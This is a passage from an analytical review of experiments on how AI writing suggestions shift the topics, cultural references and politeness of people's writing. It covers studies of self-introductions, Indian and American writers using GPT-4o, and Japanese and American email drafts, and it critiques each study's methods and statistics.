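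The other two regressions give mixed support. People with the interests assistant wrote significantly less about work than people with the work assistant. People with the hospitality assistant also wrote less about work, but not significantly so. The hospitality regression as a whole did not predict word counts significantly better than the average word count would. A later paper, *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), summarizes the experiment more cautiously, as showing that adopting suggestions changed what people wrote about.

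Better evidence came from *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed 1,291 sessions from an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. People wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society, 462 of them unaided and the rest with an assistant that argued for one side. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and global connectivity. For each suggestion a person saw on a topic, their post contained 4.43 more words about it. The increase was 1.95 words when the researchers counted only what people had typed themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of typing something about it by 1.65.

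Some of this correlation probably runs the other way, because someone already writing about bullying would see more suggestions about bullying. The words people typed also include elaborations on suggested phrases they had accepted. Bhat and colleagues describe the work as "not strictly causal". The comparison with unaided writers is stronger evidence because it used random assignment. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with either assistant covered a narrower range of topics.

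Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just done the same task, replaying each session on screen and pausing at each suggestion. Some had rejected a suggestion and then argued against it in their writing. One participant said that the positive suggestions were "making me want to argue against this". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Suggestions can therefore affect what people write even when they don't accept them, at least in opinion pieces. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also found that answers written after seeing an AI suggestion resembled it in wording and structure more than unaided answers did, though not consistently in meaning.

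It is less clear how far this applies to personal introductions. A person who sees an unwanted sentence about a career has nothing to rebut and can type something else, but someone who is unsure what to say about themselves may follow the suggestion.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The main finding, that different assistants led to different self-descriptions, depends on the coding rather than the regression. The two coders knew which assistant each person had used, and they had to decide how to divide sentences that covered several topics. They agreed 87.8% of the time, but two people who expect the same result can make the same mistakes. The researchers had already trained a classifier to recognize these topics, which could have served as a blind check, but they report no results from running it on the participants' texts.

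Nobody in the experiment wrote without suggestions or with an untuned GPT-2. As with the 2018 restaurant reviews, the 12-word gap between the interests and work assistants could therefore come from either assistant or both. *Contaminated Collaboration*, by Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), shows how much an unaided group can change the interpretation. The researchers asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used a chatbot with neutral instructions, and some used one instructed to favour gender stereotypes.

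With the biased chatbot, the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent or achieving was 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. With the neutral chatbot, the gap was 3 points, which could be due to chance. Students who wrote alone also favoured men, by 12 points, so about half of the gap seen with the biased chatbot was there without any AI. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the neutral chatbot may have reduced students' existing stereotyping. Their experiment is not a replication of the 2023 one, since the students wrote about other people and had to send the chatbot at least three messages.

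The 2023 participants were also young. Of those recruited through the research platform Prolific, 68% were 18 to 24 and another 24% were 25 to 34. People at the start of their careers have less to say about work, and a middle-aged sample might have written more about it regardless of what the assistant suggested. As far as the paper reports, no guest read the introductions, so participants risked nothing by writing about the suggested topic. A real host has more reason to choose topics carefully, because they affect whether guests trust the host.

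Poddar and colleagues called for a larger replication with other tasks and models, but nobody seems to have published a direct one. Their experiment shows that an assistant tuned to push a topic can get people to write more about it when they introduce themselves. It does not show how much an ordinary assistant, without that tuning, changes what people would have written alone.

### Self-perception theory

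Like Hancock and colleagues in 2020, Poddar and colleagues suggested that changing how people describe themselves might change how they think about themselves. They based this on self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Bem, people infer their own attitudes and traits partly from their behavior, as an outside observer would. Someone unsure whether they are an outdoor person might reread their profile, see several mentions of hiking, and conclude that they are.

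The theory applies mainly when a person's own feelings are weak or ambiguous, so a profile is more likely to affect a vague trait than a settled one. It also requires people to see the behaviour as freely chosen, so a writer who attributes a statement to the software has little reason to learn anything from it. The theory therefore predicts the largest effect on people who do not notice the tool's influence. Researchers have directly studied how many people do notice.

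The 2023 experiment did not test any of this, because it did not measure how participants saw themselves. The closest later evidence concerns opinions. In the social media experiment that Bhat and colleagues reanalysed, people who wrote with an assistant that took one side also moved toward that side in a survey afterwards. This fits Bem's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the assistant's arguments persuaded them.

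In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), 28 people read versions of their own personal stories that an AI had reframed. On a five-point scale, their ratings of how well the text matched their current self fell by an average of 1.29 points, while the match with the person they hoped to be improved. These ratings show how people judged a text, not whether they changed. If anything, the drop suggests that people may resist a description they can see isn't theirs. But the closer match with their hoped-for self could give them something to grow into. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of human-computer interaction research, asks whether users in that position are pursuing a future they have chosen or one that the system has made convincing.

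*Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025) examined whether writing with AI affects people's belief that their own efforts direct their lives, and warns that well-meant instructions to the model may weaken that belief. The belief is part of how people see themselves, but it has little to do with topics. Nobody appears to have run a direct test, which would randomly assign people to assistants with different topic biases and ask them some days later how important work or hobbies are to who they are.

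### What commercial profile tools suggest

Companies now offer assistants for writing the kinds of text that Poddar and colleagues studied. Independent measurements of which topics these products favour are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from company statements and tests by journalists.

Tools for writing professional profiles are designed to emphasize work. In spring 2023, LinkedIn began offering some paying members a GPT-4 feature that writes a headline and an "about" section. According to Search Engine Journal's *LinkedIn Launches AI-Powered Features For Profile Optimization And Job Listings*, the feature picks out the most impressive parts of a member's employment and skills. TechTarget says it highlights skills, education and experience. Grammarly says its *Free AI LinkedIn Headline Generator* builds headlines from industry, expertise and career goals.

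Most people want a job site to focus on work, so the details these tools remove are more revealing. In a trial for The Washington Post's *LinkedIn Has AI to Enhance Profiles. It Made Some Sound Robotic* (2023), LinkedIn's feature cut details that had little to do with the person's career but hinted at their quirks or personality. One user, a content director at a software company, complained that it "stripped the hook I had". The feature also falsely said that a marketing director managed a team. LinkedIn told the newspaper that about 70% of people who try the feature apply its suggestions, unchanged or with a few tweaks. That figure excludes people who never tried it and counts people rather than suggestions, so it can't be compared with an acceptance rate.

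Dating app companies have been more cautious about supplying the words. Hinge (2025) introduced Prompt Feedback, a feature that checks a user's answer to a profile question and either approves it, proposes a small change or prompts the user for more detail, without offering any wording. A launch image shows it prompting a user to name specific activities they enjoy. In Hinge's own survey, 63% of users had trouble knowing what to include in a profile, and these users may be especially open to a hint about topic.

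Hinge's feature therefore also has a default, to disclose more and be specific, which suits some people's way of presenting themselves better than others'. Kwok and Vanderbilt (2025), in *How Prompt Feedback Helps You Get Unstuck While Keeping Your Voice*, acknowledge that early prototypes might have softened a joke or asked for more "when understatement was the point". They write that Hinge now holds back feedback when humour or cultural references are part of a user's story and checks its guidance against many styles of expression, but they give no results. Çelebi (2026) reports in *Bumble debuts AI guidance to optimize user bios and photo selection* that Bumble, a competitor of Hinge, launched feedback on bios worldwide in February 2026. Its advice on photos, available only in the United States, is to avoid sunglasses and add outdoor or group shots. Fortune (2025) reports a Bloomberg survey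 in which Generation Z was largely unimpressed by AI features on dating apps.

People can also ask a general chatbot for a bio, and if they tell it little, it has to fill in the gaps. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gives some idea of what it might add. The study gave several models, including GPT-4o, only the answers to a personality test and asked them to invent the person who had given them. The invented people were on average 28 to 32 years old and lived mostly in major American locations. A real user would correct a wrong age or city but might miss a less obvious assumption.

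In SlashGear's *LinkedIn Has A Few AI Features For Users To Try*, a reviewer tested LinkedIn's feature on their own headline, "Freelance Content Writer | Technology, Business, and Tea". One suggested replacement kept the freelance writing, dropped the personal detail about tea and added "engaging and readable content creation". The reviewer also noticed that the suggestions were in American English.

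## 2024 to 2025: Indian writers given suggestions that lean American

Agarwal and colleagues had Indians and Americans write the same short texts, some with suggestions from GPT-4o and some without. They posted the experiment in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They used GPT-4o without extra tuning, whereas the 2023 experiment on self-introductions used models tuned to push a topic and had everyone write with suggestions.

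### What GPT-4o offered first

The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, limiting the study to people who had lived their whole lives in one of the two countries. In a survey, the groups differed on eight of ten values, including tradition and conformity. Each person received $2 for writing four English texts of at least 50 words each, and the page blocked pasting. The writing tasks matched the layers of culture in Hofstede's "onion" model.

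| Layer | Task | GPT-4o's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Favourite food, and why | Pizza or sushi always came first |
| Heroes | Favourite celebrity or public figure, and why | Western figures came first, with one exception |
| Rituals | Favourite festival or holiday, and how you celebrate it | Christmas always came first |
| Values | Email asking your boss for two weeks' leave | Stock phrases such as "finds you well" |

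The list is only loosely "Western", since sushi is Japanese, but an American might easily give these answers. The researchers tried instructing GPT-4o to make American suggestions, but this made no visible difference. With or without the instruction, the model started with Western suggestions and switched to Indian ones once the text gave it an Indian context. They left the instruction out to keep the tool realistic.

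According to eWeek, Indians who typed "S" for a favourite actor saw suggestions for Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson rather than Shah Rukh Khan. None of the Indian participants ended up writing about the first celebrity GPT-4o suggested.

### How much people used the suggestions

GPT-4o's words made up 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one. The two groups overlapped a good deal. A randomly chosen Indian text would contain a larger share of AI writing than a randomly chosen American one about 64% of the time.

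Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, and Americans accepted 19%. In total, though, the 65 people who had suggestions accepted 1,476 of the 12,015 they saw, or 12.3%. This pooled rate is lower because it gives more weight to tasks in which people saw many suggestions. Someone who mostly types sees a new suggestion at every pause and accepts few, while someone who accepts readily finishes after seeing only a few. If one person accepts 5 of 10 suggestions and another accepts 5 of 90, their average rate is 28%, but the pooled rate is 10%.

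Many of the rejected suggestions may have gone unread, since 69% of them disappeared within half a second as the writer kept typing. Acceptance rose from 9.2% in the first third of a task, when people were settling on a subject, to 15.9% in the last third. Agarwal and colleagues think suggestions may improve as the model gets more text to work from.

The higher use among Indians could come from language rather than culture, since most Indians are not native English speakers. Buschek and colleagues had already found that non-native speakers accepted more suggestions than native speakers, in a sample with many Europeans. Agarwal and colleagues mention this explanation, along with research that found that people outside the West trust AI more.

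The researchers also report that Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans, and they call this difference large and highly significant (d = 0.91). That conclusion comes from a statistical mistake. They drew 100 random samples from each group's tasks, calculated the percentage in each sample, and then ran a test that treated those percentages as independent observations. Drawing 10,000 samples would have made the result look even more certain without adding any participants.

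The spread of those percentages, which shows how uncertain each one is, was 4.2 points for Indians and 4.8 for Americans. The difference between them therefore has a margin of about 6.4 points (the square root of 4.2² + 4.8²), so a gap of 4.1 points could easily be due to chance. Indians also accepted more suggestions, so they had more chances to change one.

### Did Indians gain less from each suggestion?

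Suggestions saved both groups time. Indian participants took an average of 278 seconds per task without them and 180 with them, a drop of 35%. Americans went from 232 seconds to 161, a drop of 30%. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI benefits Americans more, because Indians needed more suggestions to get a similar saving. They measured this as:

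productivity per suggestion = (words written ÷ seconds taken) ÷ suggestions accepted

Indians scored lower, even when the researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions. The researchers call this a quality-of-service harm, meaning that a product works less well for some groups than for others.

However, the formula divides a person's whole writing speed, rather than the speed they gained, by the number of suggestions they accepted, so it does not measure a benefit. Suppose two people each write 60 words in 150 seconds, or 0.4 words per second. If one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts four, they score 0.2 and 0.1, whether or not the suggestions helped either of them. A group that accepts more suggestions will therefore tend to score lower.

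A rough alternative is to compare the time saved with the share of text that came from GPT-4o. Indians saved 35% of their time with 53% AI text, and Americans saved 30% with 42%. Time saved per percentage point of AI text was therefore nearly the same, at 0.66 points for Indians and 0.71 for Americans. The published numbers show little loss for Indians. Western defaults could still plausibly slow them down, since they have to read past suggestions like Scarlett Johansson when they want to write about Shah Rukh Khan.

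### Did Indian writing become more American?

The researchers measured homogenization by computing the cosine similarity between each Indian text and every American text on the same topic. The average similarity rose from 0.48 when both texts were written without suggestions (2,784 pairs) to 0.54 when both were written with them.

| Texts compared | Increase in similarity when writers had suggestions (d) |
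|---|---|
| Indian with Indian | 0.26 |
| American with American | 0.33 |
| Indian with American, suggestions for both | 0.44 |
| Indian with American, suggestions for Indians only | 0.22 |
| Indian with American, suggestions for Americans only | 0.12 |

Texts became more alike both within each country and between the two. Text length is a possible source of error, an objection raised in the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), but it is less of a worry here because texts in all four groups were about equally long.

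A bigger problem is that the scores are not independent. Each Indian text written with suggestions appears in 29 of the comparisons with American texts, so one odd text shifts 29 scores. The statistical test treated all 6,960 scores as separate evidence, although they came from 118 people, and produced a t-statistic of 17.9. The usual threshold for significance is about 2. With one score per person, a d of 0.44 would have given about 2.4. The right figure is probably between 2.4 and 17.9, because averaging many scores per person removes some noise. Writing from the two countries probably did converge, but this is much less certain than the paper's p-values imply.

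Whether a rise in similarity is statistically significant depends heavily on the method of comparison. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* compared each of 47 people's writing with and without seeing an AI suggestion. Their writing's similarity in meaning to the suggestion rose from 0.642 to 0.676 when they had seen it, but this rise of 0.034 was not significant (p = 0.086). In the Indian and American data, the pairwise test gave a p-value below 0.001 for a smaller rise of about 0.015 (d = 0.12).

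The evidence for a move toward American writing in particular is weaker and comes from the last two rows of the table. Suggestions moved Indians' texts toward unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' texts toward unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). The two shifts differ by about 0.01 on the similarity scale, and the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

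Heavier use of the suggestions by Indians would also create such a gap, even if GPT-4o had no lean. On a style scale where unaided Indian writing is at 0 and unaided American writing is at 10, a model with no lean would be at 5. If 53% of the Indian text and 42% of the American text came from that model, Indians would move 2.65 points toward Americans and Americans would move 2.1 points toward Indians, making the Indian shift 1.26 times as large. In the experiment it was about 1.8 times as large. A lean toward American style could explain the difference, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish one.

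Agarwal and colleagues answer that heavier use is part of the finding, because people in different cultures do use AI differently. This is a fair reply about what happens when Indians use such a tool, but it doesn't show whether the model's text is more American than Indian. The strongest evidence on that narrower question is still the suggestions themselves, which started with pizza and Christmas.

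### Guessing the writer's country

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess from a text's embedding whether an Indian or an American had written it. It was right for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of texts written with suggestions, so most texts still carried clear signs of where their writer was from even with suggestions. The p-value of 0.03 for the drop is again too low, because the test treats 20 training runs on largely the same texts as independent.

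Emails lost more of those signs. On the requests for leave alone, the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them, or from about 44 of 53 emails to 39 of 65. That is only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian", since Indians wrote 36 of those 65 emails.

This is the most striking number in the paper, because a request for leave rarely mentions foods, festivals or film stars that could reveal the writer's nationality. But it does not show that the emails became American. GPT-4o's most common suggestions for this task were stock phrases that requested a two-week leave or hoped the email "finds you well". If everyone uses the same phrases, a classifier can't distinguish Indian writers from American ones, whichever country the phrases come from. Buschek and colleagues saw similar phrases spread among users of GPT-2, most of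 whom were neither Indian nor American.

The researchers tested whether the other texts had changed in style too, or had only lost their Indian names and dishes. They retrained the classifier on small random selections of the 3,072 numbers in each embedding, as few as 12, and accuracy was still lower for texts written with suggestions. They argue that so few numbers are unlikely to capture details such as the name of a dish. But an embedding spreads information about a text's subject across many of its numbers, so a small random selection can still reflect whether the text is about biryani or pizza. Replacing every food, festival and person with a neutral placeholder would have been a clearer test.

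### Grammar and word variety

Corrected grammar can't be the main reason why the Indian and American texts became more alike. The researchers ran every text through LanguageTool, a program with more than 6,000 grammar rules. They switched off its spelling rules because these flagged Indian names as mistakes. With suggestions, errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the drop was significant only for Americans.

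The grammar check does not rule out a broader shift toward standard English. One unaided Indian writer, describing a current habit, wrote "I used to worship goddess Laxmi along with my family". Many Indians use "used to" this way, but an American would take it to mean the writer had stopped. The sentence is grammatical, so a grammar checker would probably not flag it. If GPT-4o's continuations replaced sentences like this, the texts would move toward American usage without changing the error count.

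Word variety is a more specific sign that Indian participants' writing moved toward the Americans'. The researchers divided the number of different words in each text by the total number of words, so "the food is the best" scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Without suggestions, Indians scored lower than Americans (d = 0.41). With suggestions, Indians' scores rose and no longer differed significantly from Americans' scores, which stayed about the same. The model's vocabulary thus seems to be about as varied as the American participants'.

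In this one respect, vocabulary diversity, Indian writing did move to where American writing already was. This change is harder to call a loss, because the Indian writers' vocabulary became more varied. Sakai and colleagues nonetheless cite the experiment as evidence that AI tools reduce vocabulary diversity.

### Diwali and biryani

The researchers also read the Indian texts and compared descriptions of the same festival or dish. One unaided writer described Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi with the family, set off crackers, light earthen lamps and worship cows. After another participant typed "My favorite festival is Di", GPT-4o completed the name and added "because of". That text, much of which could also describe Christmas, mentions sweets, new clothes and gifts but no goddess, and ends by calling Diwali "a time filled with happiness and warmth".

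The biryani texts differ in a similar way. An unaided writer cooks the dish "in Malabar style" with nutmeg, serves it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, and adds that the Mughals are supposed to have brought it to India. A writer given suggestions praises its "rich flavors and spices" and says that it "melts in my mouth". The second text also includes the question "which is your favorite type of biryani?", which reads like a chatbot's question that the writer left in.

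Agarwal and colleagues argue that words such as "rich" and "aromatic" describe Indian food as an outsider would, as something exotic. They call this a Western gaze. In their view, even people who kept writing about Indian subjects lost some of their own way of describing them.

These comparisons are between different people, and the paper doesn't count how many texts lost religious or regional detail, so its examples illustrate the loss without showing how common it was. Some of them also don't fit its argument neatly. The paper names firecrackers as a detail missing from the Diwali texts written with suggestions, but the one it prints says that the family "burst fireworks". The writer who called nutmeg one of the "exotic ingredients" in biryani had no AI help. An assisted text about Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, still describes a ritual bath, prayers at home and the offering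 of a special dish to the gods.

### What people chose to write about

The experiment contains little evidence that many people gave up their own choice for a suggested one, like the imaginary Shah Rukh Khan fan who settles for Sylvester Stallone. Christmas was the first festival suggested, but Indians wrote about it at nearly the same rate with suggestions (5 of 36, or 13.9%) as without them (3 of 24, or 12.5%). Three Indians chose sushi with suggestions and none did without them. If three of the 60 had wanted to write about sushi anyway, there was still about a 21% chance that all three would be in the group with suggestions.

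The paper reports that 54% of Indians writing without suggestions (13 of 24) chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of those with suggestions (16 of 36). But in the appendix's list of names, 23 of the 36 people with suggestions (64%) chose an Indian. Five chose Shah Rukh Khan, four chose the former president A.P.J. Abdul Kalam, and 14 others each chose a different Indian. The figure of 16 appears to be the number of different Indian names, whereas the 13 for the unaided group is a number of people. Counting people in both groups, the share choosing an Indian was slightly higher with suggestions, by an amount that could be due to chance.

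Two participants who received suggestions wrote about Stallone, and nobody without suggestions did. But Agarwal and colleagues say that the sample is too small for firm conclusions about choices, and that participants often passed over the first suggestions in favour of what they preferred. This fits the low acceptance rate at the start of each task.

In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, the assistant changed how much people wrote about each topic. That assistant kept returning to its topic, while GPT-4o adapted once it recognized an Indian subject. People may also be less willing to change their favourite actor than their plan for an introduction. In this experiment, the suggestions seem to have affected how Indians described things more than which things they chose.

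### Later experiments with Indian writers

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model made in India would do better. The researchers gave 55 Indian participants the same tasks with suggestions from Sarvam-M, which the Indian company Sarvam built by further training a model from the French company Mistral. They compared the results with 24 Indians who wrote unaided and 36 who used GPT-4o. The Indian groups in the first experiment were the same sizes, so the researchers probably reused its data. If so, only the Sarvam-M data is new.

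For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and the Pakistani activist Malala Yousafzai. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, but described it in the same general terms as GPT-4o did. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

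The researchers then told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user. All of its first suggestions became Indian, but the descriptions stayed much the same, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Similarity to unaided Indian writing also barely changed, averaging 0.559 for texts written with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M, and 0.578 with Sarvam-M and the added instruction.

The first experiment's result about direction, an effect of 0.22, implies that Indian texts written with GPT-4o had a similarity of about 0.51 to unaided American texts. If the two papers used the same embedding model, comparing this figure with the scores above shows that the Indian texts had moved toward American writing but were still closer to ordinary Indian writing.

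A tool that defaulted to Indian culture would also have to favour some Indians over others. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Qwen, about everyday customs in India without naming a region. The models chose customs from central and northern India more often than they would have if they had chosen evenly across regions, and mostly chose those from the west and east less often. Several people in the first experiment wrote about southern festivals such as Onam, Pongal and Ugadi. A tool that suggested Diwali to all of them would replace an American norm with a dominant Indian one.

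A separate team, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), ran the second follow-up, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They mainly wanted to test whether telling people about an AI's values makes them rely on it less. In the study, 73 Indians and 76 Americans each completed two tasks adapted from the first experiment, again with suggestions from GPT-4o. Among participants who were told nothing about the AI's values, GPT-4o's words made up 51% of Indian texts and 22% of American ones. Across all participants, Indians accepted 10% of suggestions and Americans accepted 5%.

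Indians again used more of the suggested text than Americans did. The gap was wider than in the first experiment because Americans relied on GPT-4o far less, while Indians relied on it about as much. One possible reason for the drop is that the recruitment notice said the study was collecting personal stories from around the world, which the researchers hoped would discourage people from relying on the tool.

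Indians and Americans modified suggestions at similar rates, which does not support the claim that Indians have to correct them more often. The new experiment did not test the homogenization result. Everyone in it had suggestions, so Gao and colleagues had no unaided texts from either country to help them measure whether GPT-4o had brought Indian writing closer to American writing.

Their reading of the texts suggests that American writers also produce vague, cheerful descriptions. Across both countries, 43% of the texts about food and festivals mentioned community or celebration without much detail. One typical phrase about Diwali was "enjoying traditional foods and spending time with family". Some of the loss attributed to a Western gaze in the first experiment may therefore come from a general blandness common to both groups.

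No published study seems to have repeated the full design, including unaided writers from both countries, with a model newer than GPT-4o. A newer model might recognize an Indian cue sooner, or describe Diwali better once it has. Neither improvement would determine what it suggests to someone who has typed only "My favorite food is".

### AI colonialism or convenience

Agarwal and colleagues call their results concrete evidence of "AI colonialism". They draw on the idea of neocolonialism, in which richer countries keep control over former colonies through markets, technology and culture instead of territory. In their account, Western technology companies pay workers in poorer countries very little to label training data, then use that data to build products around Western norms. People elsewhere who use these products start to write in more Western ways, even though they approve every suggestion.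 Their texts go online and become training data for later models, which strengthens the lean toward Western norms.

The researchers also argue that people who keep seeing one culture's norms as they write may start to treat those norms as the only correct ones and think less of their own culture. They call this "cognitive imperialism", a term from work on Indigenous knowledge by Marie Battiste and James Youngblood Henderson.

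The researchers tested only the claim about writing. They did not measure what participants thought of their own culture, and a single session cannot show a feedback loop between users and future models. They also did not ask participants why they accepted suggestions, so a less political explanation is possible.

Participants earned a fixed $2, had to write at least 50 words, and took a third less time with suggestions. Some may have accepted a phrase like "rich flavors and spices" because it was true enough and saved typing. Others may have wanted help with standard English, which is useful to anyone who writes for international clients or employers. Sakai and colleagues also could not tell whether people accepted AI drafts because of ease, trust or efficiency. In their experiment, Americans also shifted when they received a Japanese-style draft.

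Some evidence supports treating this as a matter of personal preference. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) found no link between writers' preferences about cultural nuance and where they lived or which languages they spoke. But these professional writers were giving opinions, which may differ from what people accept while typing. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) argues that replacing the Indian "Kindly revert back" with the standard English "Please respond" removes a signal of respect.

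Convenience explains why people accept suggestions, but not why the suggestions start with pizza and Christmas. Offering dosa and Diwali first would save an Indian writer at least as much effort. The colonial argument is strongest on this point because it concerns who sets the default. Accepting a suggestion can be a sensible way to save time, even when the defaults were designed around other people and users of an embedded tool have no say in them.

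The colonial argument is weaker at explaining who is responsible. Sarvam-M came from an Indian company that wanted to serve Indian users, but it also suggested pizza, so replacing an American company with an Indian one did not remove the American lean. *Fluent but Foreign* attributes this mainly to a shortage of training text written by Indians about their own lives. That shortage may itself reflect unequal wealth and power, as the colonial argument would predict.

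A better test of the two explanations would give Indian writers a choice between two equally convenient suggestions. After "My favorite food is biryani because", one could praise its rich flavours and the other could mention nutmeg and date chutney. If most people chose the general phrase, that would show they preferred it. If most chose the specific one, the bland texts in these experiments would be due to GPT-4o's suggestions.

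## 2026: Email drafts and rewriting tools change politeness and national style

By 2026, email programs were writing whole messages for ordinary users. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced that "Help me write" was now free for everyone. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) reports that the free version started in the United States, in English only. According to Google's data, 70% of business customers who used the tool took its suggestion.

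AI drafts and rewrites determine far more of a message than inline suggestions do, including the greeting, the number of apologies and how bluntly the sender says no.

### Emails to a boss in Japan and the United States

Sakai and colleagues asked full-time employees in Japan and the United States to imagine a supervisor they had worked with for years and write that person three emails in their own language. One email asked for three days' leave at short notice for a friend's wedding, one objected to a change in how a project collected data, and one turned down extra work. Participants wrote the first email without help and could request a draft for each of the other two. One draft was low-context (direct) and the other was high-context (indirect and apologetic). The main analysis covers the 86 Japanese and 89 Americans who requested both drafts.

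In the high-context draft of the leave request, the sender apologizes five times and "humbly" asks for permission. In the low-context draft, the sender doesn't apologize and says that missing the wedding "is truly not an option for me".

The researchers counted 20 kinds of high-context markers and scored each email by the number of markers per 100 words. Eight kinds signaled indirectness, such as hedges and rhetorical questions. The other 12, such as thanks and polite requests, softened an imposition. For example, "I sincerely apologize for the inconvenience, but would it be possible to reconsider the timing?" has 15 words and three markers ("sincerely", the apology and the polite request), so it scores 20. Whole emails score lower because most of their sentences state facts. In a 100-word email, one extra apology adds about one point.

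The score is a rough measure of cultural style. The stock phrase "I hope this email finds you well" counts as a high-context marker, although the low-context leave request opens with it and GPT-4o suggested it in the India and US experiment. A single bilingual coder counted the markers. The coder used English translations of the Japanese emails and checked them against the originals, and so knew which country each email came from.

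Without AI, Japanese participants scored significantly higher than Americans, mainly because they used more apologies, polite requests and intensifiers such as "sincerely". The table shows how far the drafts moved each group from its unaided score and how much of the final emails came from the drafts.

| Writers | Draft | Change in score | Share of final email from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Low-context (mismatched) | −3.70 | 87% |
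| Japanese | High-context (matched) | +0.23 | 90% |
| American | Low-context (matched) | −0.53 | 95% |
| American | High-context (mismatched) | +4.90 | 94% |

Japanese participants became more direct with the low-context draft, and Americans became more apologetic with the high-context one. One American's email opened with "Thank you for your hard work", a literal translation of a standard Japanese office greeting, then apologized for the inconvenience during the boss's busy schedule.

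Sakai and colleagues infer that AI's influence on writing may not depend on Western models or colonial history. The experiment supports this only as a claim about how writers behave, since people in both countries sent drafts in the other country's style. It doesn't show that both groups are equally exposed to such drafts, and an American who asks for an email in English is unlikely to get one modelled on Japanese office manners.

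### Why the mismatched drafts caused larger shifts

The researchers also conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's own culture. But if people keep nearly all of a draft, a larger shift from a mismatched draft follows almost by arithmetic. Suppose a share r of the final email comes from the draft, and the writer fills in the rest in their usual style. Then:

change in score ≈ r × (draft's score − writer's unaided score)

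In an invented example, the low-context draft scores 6 and the high-context draft scores 10.5. Japanese writers score 10 on their own, Americans score 6.5, and everyone takes 90% of their email from the draft. The Japanese writers' scores shift by −3.6 with the low-context draft and +0.45 with the high-context one, while the Americans' shift by −0.45 and +3.6. The draft closer to a writer's own style changes little because it already resembles what they would have written. These shifts are close to the real pattern, even though everyone in the example relies equally on both drafts.

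The researchers' statistical model supports this. For each extra point in a person's unaided score, the change in their score with a draft was 0.93 points lower. If everyone had sent the same draft untouched, this figure would be exactly 1, because everyone would have ended up with the same score. Some of the effect would appear without AI, since a person whose first email happens to be unusually polite will tend to write a less polite second one. Still, the figure suggests that the final emails depended little on how people wrote on their own.

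A mismatch did not seem to make a draft more persuasive, judging by how much of their text people took from it. Japanese writers took slightly less from a mismatched draft, and for Americans the difference could be due to chance. Japanese writers still took 87% of their words from a draft that was too blunt for them, even though they were writing to a superior, where bluntness carries a social risk.

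That percentage doesn't count text people deleted from the draft, so it can understate how much they edited. An American whose only edit was to delete every apology from the high-context draft would still score 100%. The large rise in American scores suggests that few people did this.

Many participants seem not to have minded the mismatch. When the researchers asked which draft felt more natural, 49% of Japanese participants chose the matched draft, 19% chose the mismatched one and 23% said both were equally natural. Among Americans, the figures were 30%, 22% and 40%. So about four in ten Japanese and six in ten Americans found the mismatched draft at least as natural as the matched one. However, the two drafts were for different situations, so some people may have been judging the situation more than the style.

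### How far the email results apply to real tools

The unaided email always came first, so participants may have been more tired or less careful by the time they saw the drafts. This cannot explain why the two drafts pushed people in opposite directions, but it could have affected the size of the shifts.

The drafts were also more extreme than usual. The researchers generated 54 candidates with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompting each model in English and in Japanese. For each type of email, they picked the scenario with the widest gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring drafts and used those two drafts, to give the experiment the best chance of detecting an effect.

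All three low-context drafts came from English prompts and all three high-context drafts from Japanese prompts. A Japanese employee who asks for an email in Japanese would therefore usually get one closer to the matched draft. Across all 54 candidates, those from Japanese prompts averaged a score of 10.5 and those from English prompts 7.8.

The drafts also differed by model. With Japanese prompts, Claude's drafts averaged 11.9 and GPT-5.5's averaged 8.1, though each average comes from only nine drafts. If Japanese employees sent these drafts mostly unchanged, switching assistants would change their emails about as much as the mismatched draft did in the experiment.

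The analysis left out people who did not request both drafts, which excluded 50 of 139 Americans but only 3 of 89 Japanese participants. Some who requested neither draft said that writing the email themselves felt "more genuine" or that they didn't trust AI with delicate matters. If the Americans who skipped the high-context draft kept to their usual style, the average shift for all 139 would be roughly 3 to 4 points instead of 4.9. The Japanese average would hardly change.

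Participants with the same scenario and draft type all saw the same text, while newer products try to imitate each user's writing. Google announced in *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) that drafts can now match the tone and style of a person's earlier emails. If this works, the draft starts closer to the person's own style and the shift should be smaller. The announcement gives no figures on how well the matching works. Matching would also be less useful to someone whose earlier emails were mostly AI drafts.

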